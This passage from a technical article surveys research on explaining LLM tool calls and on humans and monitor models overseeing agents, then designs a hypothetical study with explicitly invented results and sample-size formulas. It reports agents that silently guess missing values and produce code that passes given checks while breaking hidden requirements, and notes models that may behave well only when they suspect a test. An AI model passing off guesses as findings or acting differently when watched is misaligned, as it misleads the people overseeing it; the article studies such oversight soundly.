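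The benefits of the training also extended to hints planted in prompts, which were not in the training data. One test added the user's opinion to a question about a moral dispute, then asked the model whether its answer would change without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9 per cent of those where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B still answered yes much too rarely, in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered. Its AUROC improved anyway, because AUROC depends on how a model ranks the cases and not on the threshold for answering yes.

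A model that predicts itself well might be drawing on its own internal state, or it might have learned how it tends to behave. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign that either had privileged access to its own internal state. A developer could therefore train a separate model to predict tool calls without changing the model that makes them.

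Mayne and colleagues found instead that a model's own explanation helped observers more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as evidence of self-knowledge. The two studies differ enough that both could be right, since one concerns free-text explanations of simple classifications and the other trained yes/no predictions about odd behaviour.

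Training models to write full explanations of their behaviour worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to five observer models. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference to any of them. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A strong observer can already work out much from the transcript, so trusting a wrong explanation harms its predictions more. Results from one observer may therefore not hold for another, and nobody has established how a human developer would compare with these observers.

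Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that yes/no predictions are little use by themselves, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Swapping two schemas and asking about Lyon another 30 times would take very little effort. They see the task as a proxy for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it treated the situation as a likely test.

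### People checking agents' work

Developers who review an agent's work usually want to catch its mistakes, so testing whether they can do that is closer to application-grounded evaluation than testing whether they can predict its next answer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes earlier interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight in practice as spot-checking and heuristic judgement rather than full review.

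Spot checks miss many defects when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the checks provided but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. A get_forecast call with the wrong date would be a similar kind of defect, because it fits the schema and returns a believable answer.

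People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have been spent fixing it. Experienced Python programmers did better than beginners, but frequent use of AI agents made no difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from just six people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

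*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a better record of the agent's steps would help. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI's standard display lists every action with a short description and a screenshot.

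In their first study, one task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three of the people involved noticed, and they didn't reach the right answer either. The estimate resembles the guessed value in the Market Trends example, except that people had to find the estimate in a long record of actions.

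The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The study used different tasks for each summary, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed mostly the agent's plan, and people can easily mistake a sensible plan for a well-executed one.

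In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the standard display with a version that added the list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence.

| Measure | Standard display | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

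The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but rejected two more correct answers with the standard one. The new display helped people find errors faster, but it also made them surer of the wrong answers they accepted. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction.

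Nobody appears to have given people templated and free-form reasoning for the same tool calls and measured which better helps them predict the calls or find mistakes. The list of requirements and assumptions is the closest thing to a reasoning template in these studies. Its assumptions serve the same purpose as the fifth step of Dang and colleagues' template, which should reveal guessed values. But the researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's record, while a model filling in a template might leave out the assumption that matters.

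The list also put a green tick beside each requirement listed as met in the agent's record, even when the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The approval at the end of Dang and colleagues' template could have the same effect.

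## How would one compare two tool-calling systems for interpretability?

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two prompts makes the same model's tool calls easier to understand. One prompt asks for Dang and colleagues' seven steps before every call, and the other only asks the model to think step by step. The study sketched here has invented settings and results, but the formulas and the published studies that inform it are real.

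### One decision and one user

The study examines only which tool the model calls, because the same reasoning can explain a date argument well and the choice of tool badly. Each request comes with two tools that could plausibly handle it. The explanations are for a developer who checks logged calls for errors and tries to predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

If the user is an automated monitor, the study could follow the design of *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), which pauses an agent before its tool calls run and uses a coin flip to decide whether a reviewing model checks them. The reviewer sees the conversation, the proposed calls and the schemas, and either approves the calls or replaces them. Using a coin flip to decide whether the monitor also sees the agent's reasoning would show how much the reasoning helps the monitor.

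Chaduvula and colleagues compared two ways of explaining why agents fail, but the second explained a separate model's predictions rather than the agent's behaviour. The first was trace-based diagnosis, in which GPT-5 read the log of each run, but not its outcome, and flagged problems in six categories. On 50 airline customer service tasks, it flagged the agent for losing track of the task's state in 52.6 per cent of failed runs and 19.4 per cent of successful ones. The second, attribution, gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict a run's success from GPT-5's flags, then used SHAP, a common attribution method, to score how much each flag contributed to the predictions.

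Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can rank problems across many runs, while trace-based diagnosis can also locate the failure in a particular run. But SHAP could not have located a failure, because its only inputs were six yes-or-no flags from the trace-based method, and it explained the small model's predictions rather than the agent's choices. Nobody tested the diagnoses independently by fixing a flagged problem and rerunning the agent to see whether it then succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational.

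The samples are also small. On 33 web tasks, GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool only in failed runs, but just two runs succeeded. Even if the flag were unrelated to success, there would be more than a one-in-four chance that neither successful run was flagged. For the airline tasks, the published percentages imply 31 successes, but the results table lists 28.

A fair test of attribution in the tool-call study would apply it to the probability that the model names get_forecast. Observers would then use the attribution results to answer the same questions as observers who read the model's reasoning.

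### The same calls

If the template made the model more accurate, observers might predict its calls better just because they know which tool is right. The researcher therefore compares the two versions on identical calls. She runs each of 1,000 requests 20 times with each prompt and, for each request, picks one run from each version in which both made the same call. Suppose 800 requests yield such a pair, and the shared call names the wrong tool in 200 of them. The results then apply only to these 800 requests, so she should also report how many were dropped and how accurate each version was on all 1,000. She should not require the same call in all 20 runs, because that would remove the near ties in which list order matters most.

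Even when the calls are matched, the observer's own knowledge of the task can distort the comparison. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain the decisions of other models and scored each explanation by simulatability, with a second language model as the observer. On three familiar datasets, one of them about diabetes, a language model with no tools for examining the explained classifier scored 0.74, where guessing scores about 0.5. Their own method, FAX, which tests the claims in a draft explanation by editing the input and rerunning the explained model, scored only 0.70. The language model without tools probably did well because it had already learned what tends to predict diabetes, and the classifier had learned much the same thing.

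Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. FAX scored 0.71, while the language model without tools fell to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text. Most of the drop came from a dataset about reoffending, and the score rose on the diabetes dataset. This is therefore only a rough check.

The main test of FAX used three models that play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Training had rewarded one for finding diamonds and another for collecting items, and had penalised the third for attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game was not enough to predict these players. FAX scored 0.46, and the best alternative scored 0.20. In one example, two of the players take the same action in the same situation for different reasons. An explanation could reveal the same kind of difference between two tool-calling systems whose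 calls match.

For tool calls, the equivalent precaution is to include many prompt changes after which the model picks the less suitable tool. An observer who always predicts the more suitable tool will get those wrong. Every explanation should also be tested on the same changes. Kim and colleagues instead derived their tests from each explanation's own claims, and acknowledge that an explanation with a few simple claims may have faced easier tests.

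### Four measures

Each claim that someone might make about the template needs its own measure.

To test whether the reasoning affects the call, the researcher rewrites the reasons to favour the other tool, deletes any line that names a tool (including the template's draft call), and has the model write the call again.

reasoning effect = share of calls changed after the edit − share changed with the reasoning left alone

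**The reasoning mentions what changed the choice of tool.** An edit to the prompt counts as influential if it changes how often the model picks a tool by at least 30 percentage points. The study uses only edits that are influential for both versions, so that both face the same test.

mention rate = influential edits that the reasoning cites as a reason ÷ all influential edits

**The reasoning helps an observer predict the model.** Observers see a request, the model's call and a changed prompt, then predict which of the two tools the model will call next.

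prediction gain = accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy with only the call

**The reasoning helps a reviewer catch errors.** For each version, reviewers go through 400 of the matched calls, including all 200 wrong ones.

review rate = wrong calls caught ÷ minutes of review

| Measure (all results invented) | Free-form reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effect | 34% − 6% = 28 points | 15% − 5% = 10 points |
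| Mention rate | 12 of 60 = 20% | 6 of 60 = 10% |
| Prediction gain | 60% − 50% = 10 points | 70% − 50% = 20 points |
| Review rate | 120 in 400 minutes = 0.30 a minute | 104 in 260 minutes = 0.40 a minute |

On these results, the template helps observers more, even though its reasoning affects the calls less. Both can be true because the third step makes the model describe each tool's documentation, and an observer could use that description to predict later calls even if the model's own choice didn't depend on it. The template would then be useful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights were, without faithfully explaining the choice.

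The review rate needs the most care. Reviewers with the template caught more errors per minute but fewer in total, 104 compared with 120. A developer with one hour and a huge log would do better with the template, while one who must check every refund might prefer free-form reasoning. A reviewer could also raise the rate by quickly flagging everything, so the study should report false alarms on the 200 correct calls.

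A developer who wants to know why the model switches to search_web would get little help from either version, because both leave out at least 80 per cent of the influential edits. Averaging the four measures into one interpretability score would hide this.

Real studies can produce the same kind of split. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the display sped up error-finding but increased misplaced confidence. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the display's effect on accuracy ran from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, which is compatible with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit.

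Speed and accuracy can also improve together. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about what coding agents had done and where they had gone wrong. With a diagram of the agent's steps, they got 95 per cent right and took 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76 per cent and 99.7 seconds with ordinary terminal logs. They therefore gave about 1.3 correct answers a minute with the diagram and 0.46 with the logs. The study used only ten questions, each about a different run, so it is unclear how well the result would generalize to other runs.

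### Controls

A group of observers who see only the call provides the 50 per cent baseline in the table. One group is enough because the two versions made identical calls, so the researcher can score the same predictions against what each version did next.

As a control, the researcher gives some observers reasoning of equal length from another request in place of the real reasoning, in the same format. If their predictions improve as much as those of observers who read the real reasoning, the benefit comes from something other than the reasoning's content about this call, such as spending longer on the question. The researcher also gives the unrelated reasoning to the model. If it changes as many calls as the edited reasoning does, the model may need sensible text in that position without following its argument.

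Kim and colleagues used a similar control for FAX, which rewrites its explanation after testing the claims, because the rewriting alone might have improved the explanation. When they replaced the tests with a general instruction to reflect on the draft, the score was 0.18, almost the same as the 0.17 without a second pass. They did not include a version that queried the explained model equally often without targeting particular claims, so some of FAX's advantage could come from the extra queries.

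**Repeated sampling.** The model writes each call several times from the same unedited reasoning to measure how much the calls vary without any edit. This gives the 6 and 5 per cent that the table subtracts. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, would reduce this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing so because it changes the model's behaviour and can even make the results noisier.

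The two versions should also look the same on the screen. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), technical users found the root cause of a failure 42 per cent of the time with the raw log, 68 per cent with an explanation from a general-purpose language model and 89 per cent with a structured explanation. But the structured version also included a diagram and recommended fixes, so the improvement may not be due to the structure.

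If a language model labels whether the reasoning cites an edit, people should check a sample of the labels. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) cites several audits in which automated judges of agents' logs were inconsistent or disagreed with people.

### How many predictions?

Suppose the researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 60 and 70 per cent correct predictions, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for two independent groups:

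n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. (A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 356.) Showing that free-form reasoning beats the call-only baseline, 60 per cent against 50, would take about 385 per group.

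These figures assume that every prediction is independent, which would require 706 people making one prediction each. In practice each person would make many, and some people are better at it than others. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of predictions per person and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's results are. With 20 predictions each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Each group then needs about 688 predictions, or 35 people. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, each group would need 85 people.

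Pairing works in the other direction. Two people can judge each request, one with each version's reasoning, so that hard requests count equally against both. What matters then is how often exactly one of the two predictions is right. Suppose only the template's reader is right on 20 per cent of requests and only the free-form reader on 10 per cent:

n = 7.84 × (0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10²) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 228 requests

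If the two predictions were unrelated, the same formula would give 353 requests, so pairing reduces the number of requests needed only to the extent that both readers find the same requests hard. The same person shouldn't judge a request twice, because they would remember it. *From Watching to Steering* avoids this with two questionnaires that each contain all ten questions, half in each format, with the formats swapped between them. Everyone uses both formats, so differences in general ability largely cancel out.

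A study with both features needs an analysis that accounts for both, such as a mixed-effects model, which can include separate terms for people and requests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains how these models extend Miller's formulas for paired and clustered data.

Repeated runs on the same request are also clustered. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), models repeated each of 36 editing tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, and at the upper end 13 runs contained little more information than one. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, more repeats could never lower it below about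 6.6 points, so after a few repeats it is better to add requests.

Testing four measures also makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. The researcher can choose one main measure in advance or apply a correction such as Holm's. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes Holm's correction. The simplest correction lowers the threshold for each test from 5 per cent to 1.25, which raises the required sample size from 353 to about 502.

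Each measure needs its own sample-size calculation. With independent samples, distinguishing a mention rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent takes about 196 influential edits per version. Pairing reduces this number, since both versions face the same edits. The study would still need about 71 in the best case, where the template's reasoning mentions an edit only if the free-form reasoning does too. The 60 edits in the table are too few to show reliably that the versions differ on this measure.
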